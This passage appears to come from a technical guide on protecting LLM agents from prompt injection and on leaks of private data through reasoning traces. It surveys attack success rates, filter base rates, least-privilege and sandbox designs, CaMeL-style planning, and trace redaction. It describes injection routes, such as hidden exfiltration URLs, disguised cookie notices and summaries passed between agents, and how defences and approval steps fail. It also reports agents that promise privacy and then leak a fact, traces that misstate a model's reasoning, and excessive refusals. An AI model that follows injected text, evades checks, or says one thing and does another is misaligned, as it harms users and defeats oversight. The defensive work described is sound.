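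The researchers applied both methods to Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, and ran the search-based attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on 80 AgentDojo cases. With 800 attempts per case, the attack succeeded in 81.3 percent of cases against the undefended model, 78.8 percent with SecAlign training and 8.8 percent with SecPO. The model's usefulness did not noticeably fall.

This is strong evidence that training can help against adaptive attackers as well as known attacks. But the researchers switched off the model's reasoning and assumed that the software always labels untrusted text correctly. They also trained the model to ignore instructions in data, although assistants sometimes need to follow them. If Ruth asks her assistant to carry out the requests in Norvik's email, the assistant has to judge which ones she would agree to. The researchers describe this as an open problem.

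They also examined 147 attacks that still worked and found that many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one larger set of 140, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 cases, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

Leading commercial models are also vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, failed against 13 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 34 percent at the maximum budget. Some resistance also comes from refusing too much. When SecPO's developers tested models on harmless tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3 percent, and excessive refusals explained much of the gap.

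### Ten malicious documents in a million

In the earlier example of Calder's filter, fewer than one alarm in twenty was real. The share of real alarms falls further when attacks are rarer. Suppose a large company's assistants read one million documents a day, of which ten are malicious. The company's filter catches 95 percent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

On average, the filter catches 9.5 of the 10 malicious documents each day (10 × 0.95) and misses one every two days. It also flags about 10,000 harmless documents a day (999,990 × 0.01), so only about one in 1,050 flagged documents is malicious.

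If the company blocks everything the filter flags, its assistants lose 10,000 harmless documents a day, including some invoices, contracts or complaints that somebody needed to answer. These documents are also unlikely to be a random selection, because an email that asks the reader to do something looks more like an injection than a newsletter does, and it is probably more important.

If people check the alarms instead, and each alarm takes two minutes, the company needs about 333 hours of work a day, or 42 full-time reviewers. They would see a real attack roughly once in every 1,050 documents. Many successful injections look like ordinary business requests, so a tired reviewer could easily approve one.

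For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, or one harmless document in 100,000. Ordinary tests can't establish a rate that low. Vigil flagged none of Gakh and Bahsi's 1,000 harmless prompts, but a filter with a true rate of 0.3 percent would also flag none about one time in twenty. A 0.3 percent rate would still give the company 3,000 false alarms a day.

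The company could require two filters to agree before flagging an email. If both had the same error rates and made their mistakes independently, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100 a day, while the number of attacks caught would fall only from 9.5 to 9. But two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to flag the same harmless emails and miss the same attacks, so the gain would be smaller.

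### The case for imperfect filters

People who defend filters accept most of this but argue that a control can be worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. An attacker who sends a widely copied injection to thousands of companies won't tailor it to each one, and a filter that matches the text will stop it at all of them.

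Defences also make tailored attacks more expensive. A successful attack cost an average of $34.90 against SecPO's model and $5.92 against the undefended one. An attacker who wants Calder's entire supplier list would pay $35, but one seeking small gains from many targets might not. SecPO's developers suggest raising the cost further by having leading models refuse to write injections. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and some other Chinese models still help.

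Combining several weak defences can also limit the damage. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret. Each of these defences had eventually failed to protect the secrets when used alone. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past combinations of detectors too.

Filters also produce alerts. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed between 390 and 2,770 attempts to break each single defence that failed in the longer tests. On a real service, the early failed attempts would give the deployer time to suspend the account. Alerts help less against a single well-made email, but the deployer can combine them with other evidence. If only one in 1,000 falsely flagged documents were followed by a message to an unfamiliar address, the large company's reviewers could check only those cases and face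 about ten false alarms a day instead of 10,000. They would, however, miss any attack that took the data out another way.

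## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Filters and training let some injections through, so a deployer has to plan for a model that mistakes a stranger's instructions for Ruth's. Ordinary software around the model can still limit which files it opens, where it sends data and which actions it takes.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for text from an outsider to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they look for narrower agents that can.

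### Private data, outside text and a way out

Removing any one part of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, outside text and a way to send information out) stops the theft of data.

Calder could let the assistant read email only from known suppliers. This would keep a stranger's instructions from reaching the model, but not those of a thief who had broken into Norvik's mailbox. Calder could instead block the assistant's access to internal documents and the rest of Ruth's mailbox. The model might still follow a stranger's instructions, but it would have nothing worth sending. Or Calder could remove the message tool and strip links and images from answers, so the bank details would go no further than Ruth's screen.

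Each of these changes would also stop the assistant from doing some of its work. Answering Ruth's question about Norvik requires reading an outsider's email, checking an internal payment policy and messaging another company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session, and if a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's version of the third property includes changing anything, such as deleting a file, because an injection can do damage without stealing data. An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

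In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of theft, and notes that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But vendors can't do this for people who assemble their own agents from several companies' tools, since one tool may supply the private data and another may provide a way to send it out.

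### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. Ruth's assistant needs to read supplier records but not change them, and it doesn't need payroll files. Its message tool could accept only addresses already in those records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is authorised to do there.

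*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared two programs that enforce such limits on an agent's tool calls, the new APC and the earlier Progent. In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against either program. Under attack, the agents still completed 59 to 60 percent of banking tasks and 87 to 89 percent of office tasks. However, Progent relied on handwritten policies, and the APC figures assume that a person was available to approve some actions. A company whose staff make unexpected requests would find it harder to write suitable permissions.

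Access checks in retrieval apply the same principle to documents. The software removes documents the user isn't allowed to see before passing search results to the model. A document that never enters the context window can't leak through the answer or the reasoning trace. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for a shop's chatbot, which couldn't open other customers' data during a session. Even if a customer persuaded the model to try to return someone else's order, the order system would reject the request.

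These checks would have defeated Balashov and colleagues' simulated attacker but not EchoLeak, in which Copilot opened only files that its user could read.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

An injection can do far more through an agent that writes and runs programs than through a tool that sends messages. A sandbox limits those programs to the files and connections they need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that queries a company's databases and writes Python code to analyse the results. An injection in a database could make the agent write code that damages live systems or contacts an outside server, and a sandbox can block both. But the sandbox can't stop the code from putting confidential figures into the chart the agent was asked to draw.

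A sandbox also can't check how an agent uses an allowed connection. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that if the sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can send data out in a plausible message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxes also take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Deployers can restrict outgoing connections to a list of approved sites, though EchoLeak got around such a list through a single approved service. Meta suggests a stricter rule, under which an agent may open only web addresses returned by a trusted source and never one it composed itself. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both hid the stolen data in an address the model composed, so this rule should have blocked them. It would also stop an agent from writing search terms into an address to run an ordinary web search.

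### Human approval

The assistant could show Ruth each message before sending it. She would probably notice an unfamiliar address, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful user may miss data hidden in invisible characters. Checking is even harder if the user is listening to the assistant on a phone.

People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

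Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people approve out of habit. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might refuse more often. Still, a control that fails more than four times in five can't be the main protection against theft.

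Anthropic used the study to support replacing most requests with a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Like other filters, the classifier misses some attacks. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7 percent of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

Users rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. This suggests that users consider a few meaningful questions more carefully than a long series of small ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

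### Two patterns for a narrower agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep outside text from controlling an agent and apply them to ten kinds of product. Two of the designs show how much usefulness a deployer may have to give up.

In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. An injection in the order data can't affect the model, because the model never reads that data. If Calder built its assistant this way, the assistant could bring up Norvik's email for Ruth but couldn't read it to find the invoice.

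The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model read outside text only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The model plans to read the calendar and write to the boss's address, and the software refuses any other call. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents. The pattern is also weaker when the planned tools are powerful. An agent that has committed only to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

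### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with checks on the data that passes through it. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every tool call and the conditions for each.

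Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program. Whenever the program needs information from outside text, the interpreter sends that text and a question to a reading model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the reading model's reply as a value, which the planning model never receives.

The interpreter also attaches a label to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the label's two parts, which record the sources a value came from and the people who may read it. Labels carry over when the program combines values. If *R*(*a*) is the set of people who may read value *a*, then a value made from *a* and *b* has the readers

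*R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

so only people who may read both can read the result.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function the deployer has written for that tool. The policy checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies the call. The software can ask the user about a call the policy would deny.

Willison's original proposal didn't label data with its source, and DeepMind's researchers found a weakness in it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can't change the plan, but can make the model that reads them return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person. With labels, the interpreter can tell that the address came from the notes, and a policy can require someone at the company to confirm it.

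### A malicious email at Calder

If Calder rebuilt its assistant this way and Ruth asked her question about Norvik again, the planning model might write the following program, in which `ask_reader` sends a question to the reading model.

```
email = search_email("Norvik February invoice")
found = ask_reader("Is this an invoice? Yes or no", email)
if found == "yes":
    date   = ask_reader("When did it arrive?", email)
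    terms  = search_documents("payment terms")
    due    = ask_reader("When is payment due?", date, terms)
    record = search_documents("Norvik supplier record")
    send_message(to=record.address, text="We will pay on " + due)
```

The search returns a stranger's email containing instructions to collect every supplier's bank details and send them to an outside address. The program is already written by then, and it has no step that does this. The email may deceive the reading model, but that model can't search for supplier records or send a message. It can only return a wrong value for `found`, `date` or `due`. If the interpreter accepts only a date for `date`, the model can't return a paragraph of instructions in that field.

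The planning model could reasonably have decided to reply to the address given in the email. The label would then show that the address came from an outsider. If Calder's policy accepted only addresses from Ruth or from supplier records, the interpreter would block the message or ask her about it.

The labels can also block legitimate work. The payment terms come from an internal document, so only Calder's staff may read `due`, and a strict policy would stop the assistant from telling Norvik the date. Calder would have to mark the payment terms as readable by suppliers. If it marked the whole folder that way to save time, the policy would also let the assistant send suppliers everything else in the folder.

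This design also reduces leaks through reasoning traces. The planning model never receives Norvik's account number, so it can't copy the number into its trace, although the reading model still could. Willison notes that the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. In that case, the planning model's provider would never receive the contents of Ruth's mailbox.

### Results on AgentDojo

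AgentDojo's 97 tasks take place in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. Combined with 35 attacker goals, they make 949 test cases. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL originally completed 67 percent of the tasks.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with and without policies, and compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks where data came from. Some attacked runs of CaMeL did not finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

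| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

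The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Sixteen tasks are too few to measure that loss precisely, but another team found a similar result on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

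Randori avoids much of the loss by letting the planning model approve certain uses of outside data before it has seen any. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this advance approval. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases on average across five undefended models, and in 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so a score near zero would be weak evidence that a filter works. It is better evidence for CaMeL, because the planning model doesn't read the email and so can't be affected by its wording.

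CaMeL's main drawback is that it prevents the agent from finishing some tasks. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In most failures, the agent discovered partway through that it needed another step and couldn't add one. A better planning model anticipates more of these steps, so the drop in task completion may keep shrinking.

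This approach also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task that involves reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They based the time estimate on GPT-4's speed, so the delay may be shorter now. Staff also have to write and update a policy for every tool, which could be a large job in a company with hundreds of tools.

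### Later systems and products

Microsoft researchers developed an alternative called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Its planning model works one step at a time and can react to results, but the software replaces untrusted text with variable names so that the model doesn't see it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policies switched off, it reduced task completion by 6.3 percent compared with a basic agent, and practical attacks succeeded.

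In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads bug reports from the public and can also open private files and post comments. If the agent follows instructions in a malicious report and opens a file of passwords, FIDES marks everything that follows as private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. Microsoft has also built prototypes for its GitHub Copilot command-line tool and for MCP.

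The toolkit treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer at Calder forgot to label the email search tool, the software would treat a stranger's email as safe without warning anyone. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would cause more false alarms but make a missing label less dangerous.

CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules such as "never send money to a recipient taken from outside text". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to write a better plan. This catches some mistakes before the agent acts, but the original checks still have to run during the task because some facts aren't known earlier.

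Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model can't know what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with dozens of branches for possible situations. Their agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also mislead the agent while it followed its plan. Many plans included a step to close any cookie notice, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website.

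### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan, a property Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible and in what order, and outside text can only influence which of the prepared branches the agent takes. When policies are enabled, the interpreter also refuses any call whose labels break a rule. Both protections hold even if the attacker completely deceives the model that reads the outside text.

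The guarantee holds only if the planning model's own inputs are safe. If Ruth pastes a stranger's paragraph into her question, the planning model treats it as her request. An altered tool description, like the ones Microsoft warned about in MCP, would reach the planning model too.

CaMeL can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent summarised some records and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. An injection in the records passed into the summary, and the second agent's planning model treated it as part of its instructions, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack in their tests succeeded.

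The labels also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could treat an outsider's text as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer string. The interpreter could also miss information that a program reveals by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a program sets a public value to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the value keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the balance. An attacker can't write the program, so they could exploit this gap only if the program happened to contain such a step. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that rules out this kind of error, but no proof can establish that Calder has written the right policy.

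Some requests undo the protection because they ask the agent to take instructions from outside text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose any tool, and the attack succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies.

Finally, CaMeL does not check whether an answer is true. If Ruth asks for a summary of Norvik's latest email and a thief wrote it, the assistant may report that Norvik has a new bank account. The assistant has still followed its plan, which was to read one email and summarize it. The money goes to the thief if Ruth believes the summary and updates the supplier record herself.

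## Redacting, withholding and storing reasoning traces

Limits on tools can stop Ruth's assistant from sending suppliers' bank details to a stranger, but not from copying Norvik's account number into its reasoning trace, where a support engineer with access to the log could read it. To prevent that, Calder has to either keep the number from reaching the model or find it in the trace and then control what happens to the trace.

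### Removing data before the model reads it

A model can't copy information that is removed before the input reaches it. Ruth's assistant needed Norvik's account number only to check the supplier record against the invoice, so Calder's software could replace every occurrence of the number with the same placeholder, such as "account 1". The model could then tell that the two documents match without seeing the number.

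*SlotGuard* (2026) describes software that runs on the user's side and replaces private values in an agent's prompts, files and command output before they reach the provider, which may store them. It covers passwords and keys, as well as email addresses, folder names and computer names that could identify a person or company.

A placeholder for redacted text has to keep enough of the original's form for the agent to work. For example, a replacement for a folder path still has to look like a path, and a program may reject a key in the wrong format. But the form can also reveal information. A label such as "database password" shows what kind of secret it replaced, and the surrounding text may still identify the project.

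Calder's software also has to recognise private data to replace it, and it will miss some. Other data has to reach the model because the task depends on it. For example, an assistant can't compare two medicines for a patient if the software has replaced their names.

### Four kinds of detector

Private data that reaches the model may appear in its reasoning trace, so a deployer can check traces before displaying or storing them. Ahrend and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on 1,100 outputs from each of six models, generated with their step-by-step prompts.

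The pattern rules look for features such as an @ sign or a run of 12 to 19 digits. They caught every leaked email address and card number but only about half of the phone numbers. They caught no names, sexes, job titles or companies, because these have no fixed pattern.

The second detector is a classifier that uses word frequencies. It learned from 2,220 texts which words and word pairs tend to appear alongside private data. It has no information about surnames that were not in those texts, and it caught only 5 of 584 leaked names.

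GLiNER2 is an entity recogniser, a model that marks text matching a description such as "full name". It has 205 million parameters, which is small enough that a deployer could run it on its own computers.

The fourth kind is a general-purpose language model that judges whether an output contains private data. The researchers tried OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Early versions of the judge wrote long verdicts that risked leaking more data, so the researchers restricted the verdicts to a short, fixed format.

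| Detector | Leaks caught (recall) | Risk-weighted F1 | Private tokens left, as a share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 39% | 0.632 | 2.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 34% | 0.310 | 1.2% |
| GLiNER2 | 97% | 0.841 | 0.1% |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.682 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus as judge | 90% | 0.741 | 0.2% |

The recall figures come from adding up the study's detailed counts, in which GLiNER2 missed 161 of 5,697 leaks. The study's summary lists an average recall of 56 percent for GLiNER2, which doesn't fit those counts.

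Ahrend and colleagues list delay as one of their measures but publish no figures for it. Pattern rules should add almost no delay. A judging model probably adds the most, since a second large model has to process the whole output. A product that displays reasoning as the model writes it would also have to hold back each part until the detector had checked it.

### Weighting mistakes by risk

Missing a card number does more harm than missing a job title, and the risk-weighted F1 score takes this into account. An ordinary F1 score combines recall, *R*, with precision, *P*, which is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct:

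F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A detector gets an F1 score for each type of data, and the risk-weighted score is their weighted average:

risk-weighted F1 = Σ *wₖ* F1*ₖ* / Σ *wₖ*

Here *k* is a type of data and *wₖ* is its weight. The weight is 1 for names, sexes, job titles and companies; 3 for birth dates, phone numbers, email addresses and two kinds of network address; and 9 for card numbers and US social security numbers.

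Suppose a detector scores 0.9 on job titles, 0.8 on phone numbers and 0.5 on card numbers. Its risk-weighted F1 is

(1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 + 9) = 7.8 / 13 = 0.60

The unweighted mean is 0.73, which makes the detector look better than it is at protecting the most dangerous data.

Ahrend and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a judgement, and a deployer may need different ones. A dating service, for example, might consider a name much more sensitive than a network address.

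### Why no detector won throughout

Claude Opus was the best judge of leaks from Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen3, with risk-weighted scores between 0.96 and 1.00. But it scored only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1, where it missed all 50 leaked social security numbers and all 192 leaked network addresses. It also missed all 24 social security numbers that o3 leaked. GLiNER2 was the best on o3 and Claude Opus outputs, and the pattern rules were narrowly the best on DeepSeek-R1, scoring 0.64.

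Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts private data into altered contexts that detectors fail to recognise. This may explain the judge's failure, but it probably doesn't explain why GLiNER2 scored only 0.62, since GLiNER2 caught 98 percent of the same leaks.

The low score has more to do with how the test worked. DeepSeek-R1 leaked one card number in 100 trials. The pattern rules caught it without a false alarm, so they got full marks for card numbers, which carry 9 of the 37 points of weight. GLiNER2 caught it too, but its F1 of 0.02 for card numbers implies that it also flagged practically all of the 99 outputs without one. Without card numbers, GLiNER2 would have scored 0.81 and the rules 0.52. Claude Opus leaked no card numbers, and the study gave every detector a zero for that type, so none could have scored above 0.76 on its outputs.

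GLiNER2's false alarms matter for other data too. Its scores imply that it flagged all 50 DeepSeek-R1 outputs that contained no social security number. Such false alarms rarely lowered scores in this test because most outputs contained a leak, including 1,090 of Llama's 1,100. A program that flagged everything would have scored about 0.99 on Llama, slightly more than GLiNER2, and 0.63 on DeepSeek-R1, almost as much as the winner.

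The results on o3 are more informative because 399 of its outputs were clean. GLiNER2 scored 0.93 on o3's outputs, while flagging everything would have scored about 0.57. So GLiNER2 can tell private data from ordinary text in some models' outputs, but a deployer should test it on traces from its own model, including a realistic share of clean ones.

The test was also easier than real use because the researchers told GLiNER2 and the judging models which type of data to look for. None of the detectors checked whether a model had inferred something sensitive from harmless records, as in the case of the employee's job search.

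Calder knows what its tools returned, which gives it an advantage over a general detector. The models in this study always repeated a leaked item in full, so Calder's software could search each trace for the exact account and phone numbers in the records the assistant had just opened. An entity recogniser could then look for names and other details that Calder hadn't listed.

### Redacting before or after the answer

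A deployer can redact a trace before or after the model writes its answer. Green and colleagues tested redaction before the answer on eight models. They let each model finish reasoning, used GPT-4o-mini to find private details in the trace, replaced those details with placeholders, and had the model answer from the edited trace.

The answers' privacy improved by 3.1 percentage points on average, but their usefulness fell by 8.1 points. Usefulness means the share of appropriate facts the model gave, such as a patient's age to a doctor. One Llama-based model's usefulness dropped from 85 to 70 percent. The researchers believe the placeholders made models less likely to share any information.

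The answers of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did not become more private. In a further experiment, both models relied more on the personal data in the prompt than on the trace, so editing the trace had little effect on their answers.

A deployer that only wants to protect its screens and logs can avoid this loss by redacting the copy of the trace that it displays or stores. The model still works from the original, so its answer stays the same. But the original remains in the context window, where an injected instruction could get the model to repeat it, so the software should delete it once the task is finished.

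Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) object in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that a separate redaction model becomes a new target, because it receives all the private data it is supposed to remove. If Calder sent its traces to another company's judging model, that company would also receive Norvik's account number. Das and colleagues instead propose training the model itself to reason without repeating private details.

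### Training and steering models to reason privately

For this training, Das and colleagues wrote 350 examples of reasoning about medical and financial questions, with the private details left out of the reasoning. They also tested the untrained models with a long system prompt instructing them to replace private details with placeholders and reason using only the placeholders. The table shows the average share of trace tokens that were private for four of the five models. It omits the fifth because the published figures for that model are inconsistent.

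| Model | No change | Long prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Das and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o-mini's privacy ratings that prompts work better for stronger models and training for weaker ones, but counts of private tokens don't support this. Training left fewer private tokens in all four models, while the prompt made two of them slightly worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, the long prompt raised the privacy rating from 93 to 99 out of 100 even though the share of private tokens also rose. The counts are also flawed, because the program that produced them could miss private details or count harmless ones.

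The trained models' usefulness ratings fell by at most 3.3 points out of 100, so private reasoning doesn't have to reduce usefulness as much as Green and colleagues' redaction did. But the trained models also received a short privacy instruction, so the results don't isolate the effect of training. All three versions leaked most on manipulative questions, which used claims of authority or urgency to try to extract data.

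Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, change a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Inside a model, long lists of numbers represent the text so far, and each layer updates them. The researchers recorded the final layer's list at the end of each prompt and averaged it separately for prompts that led to a leak in the trace and prompts that didn't. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction associated with leaking:

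*s* = (*μ*leak − *μ*clean) / ‖*μ*leak − *μ*clean‖

When the model reads a new prompt, the software changes the list *h* at the same point to

*h*′ = *h* + λ*s*

The number λ sets the strength of the change, and the researchers chose it using separate examples. Because *s* points towards leaking, λ must be negative to steer the model away from it.

SALT reduced the share of leaking traces by 18 to 31 percent in relative terms in three models. QwQ-32B still leaked in 59.5 percent of its traces, down from 72.7 percent. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 38.5 to 31.6 percent, but its usefulness fell by 6.3 percent, more than the 5 percent limit that Batra and colleagues claim. The largest relative reduction was in a very small model that leaked in only 7.7 percent of traces before SALT and gave few useful answers with or without it.

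Steering and most training of this kind require access to the model's internals, so Calder could use them only with a downloaded model.

Sensitive conclusions are harder to train away than copied details. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to finish tasks without stating conclusions the task didn't need. The share of answers that stated an unneeded conclusion fell from 78 to 65 percent, and the model still completed 97 percent of tasks. They ran this test with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether the training would keep such conclusions out of the model's reasoning trace.

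### Logs

If the deployer stores traces, any private data that detectors and training miss will end up in the log. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the records of 45 real sessions with programming agents and found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 16 of the sessions and 1,326 records. The search relied on patterns, so some of these were probably harmless. The 208 most certain matches came from only five different keys, an average of about 40 per key, so deleting only the record where a key first appeared would have left dozens of copies behind.

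Their own audit log, Soei, filters information before saving it. For each type of event, it may store only the fields on a list, which by default excludes messages, reasoning, commands and tool output. The software then scans what remains for passwords and keys. Each entry also includes a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so the codes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. For the same 45 sessions, this log contained nothing that looked like a password or key and took up a fifth of the space.

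A log like this at Calder could show that the assistant opened Norvik's record and then sent a message, and whether each action succeeded. That might be enough to spot a theft. But it wouldn't show what the message contained or which email led the assistant to send it, so an investigator would still want the full text that David C advises deployers to consider logging.

Calder could therefore keep the list of actions for a year and delete full traces after 30 days. If its staff make 1,000 requests a day, someone who broke into the log would find 30,000 traces instead of 365,000. A shorter period would expose fewer traces, but weeks can pass between a malicious email's arrival and the theft it causes. Staff who suspect an attack need a way to keep the relevant traces from being deleted.

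The deletion also has to cover every copy. Das and colleagues point out that traces often end up in developers' dashboards and analytics systems as well as the main log. Calder can delete those copies, but not the ones its provider keeps.

### Session files

A deployer should scan session files for secrets before sharing them with anyone, including a supplier helping to fix a fault. Scanning doesn't work on encrypted reasoning blocks, which can hold passwords that no longer appear in the visible text, as Panfilov and colleagues found.

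The safest rule is to assume every encrypted block contains a secret and delete it before sharing the session file. Readers lose nothing, because they couldn't read the block anyway, but an agent continuing the session would have to work without its earlier reasoning. If a session with its blocks is already public, the owner should replace any password or key the agent handled, since other people may have copies of the file.

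Providers have since changed how they accept blocks, but a block's owner can't tell whether the change protects a block published earlier. That depends on whether the provider would still decrypt the block for someone else. No provider had described its encryption in detail as of July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues.

### Who should be able to read a trace

The points so far are all reasons to let fewer people read reasoning traces and to keep fewer copies of them. But the people responsible for an agent also use its traces to find out why it did something, and sometimes to catch it doing something wrong.

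Withholding reasoning traces would hide mismatches between what agents write and what they do. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse the web after learning a private fact about the user, such as which subscription the user has. An agent could reveal the fact through what it clicked. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, before reaching the page where this could happen, the agent wrote that it would not share the fact. It revealed the fact anyway in 784 of those 1,383 sessions. In one, Claude noted that it was going ahead without sharing the user's subscription plan and then opened the help guide for that plan.

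The agent's notes show that it had identified the fact as private but missed that a click could reveal it. Someone who saw only the clicks might conclude that the agent hadn't identified the fact as private, and add another instruction to protect it, when the problem calls for a different fix.

The same result shows the risk of relying on traces alone. The agent's stated intention was good in all 1,383 sessions, so an auditor who read only the notes would have approved the 784 that leaked. According to Anthropic research that Das and colleagues cite, a trace also may not show how the model actually reached its answer.

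Showing users the full trace gives them the best chance of noticing a problem in time to stop it. Ruth might see her assistant mention an instruction she never gave. But traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and she is unlikely to read many of them. Full display also suits an internal assistant better than a public one. Ruth is already allowed to see Norvik's record, but a hospital portal's trace could show one patient another's record.

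A summary is short enough to read, and the model that writes it can leave out account numbers. But the model may also leave out the one line that would have alerted Ruth. A summary could also make an inferred secret more obvious, because summaries tend to keep conclusions such as "the employee may be looking for another job".

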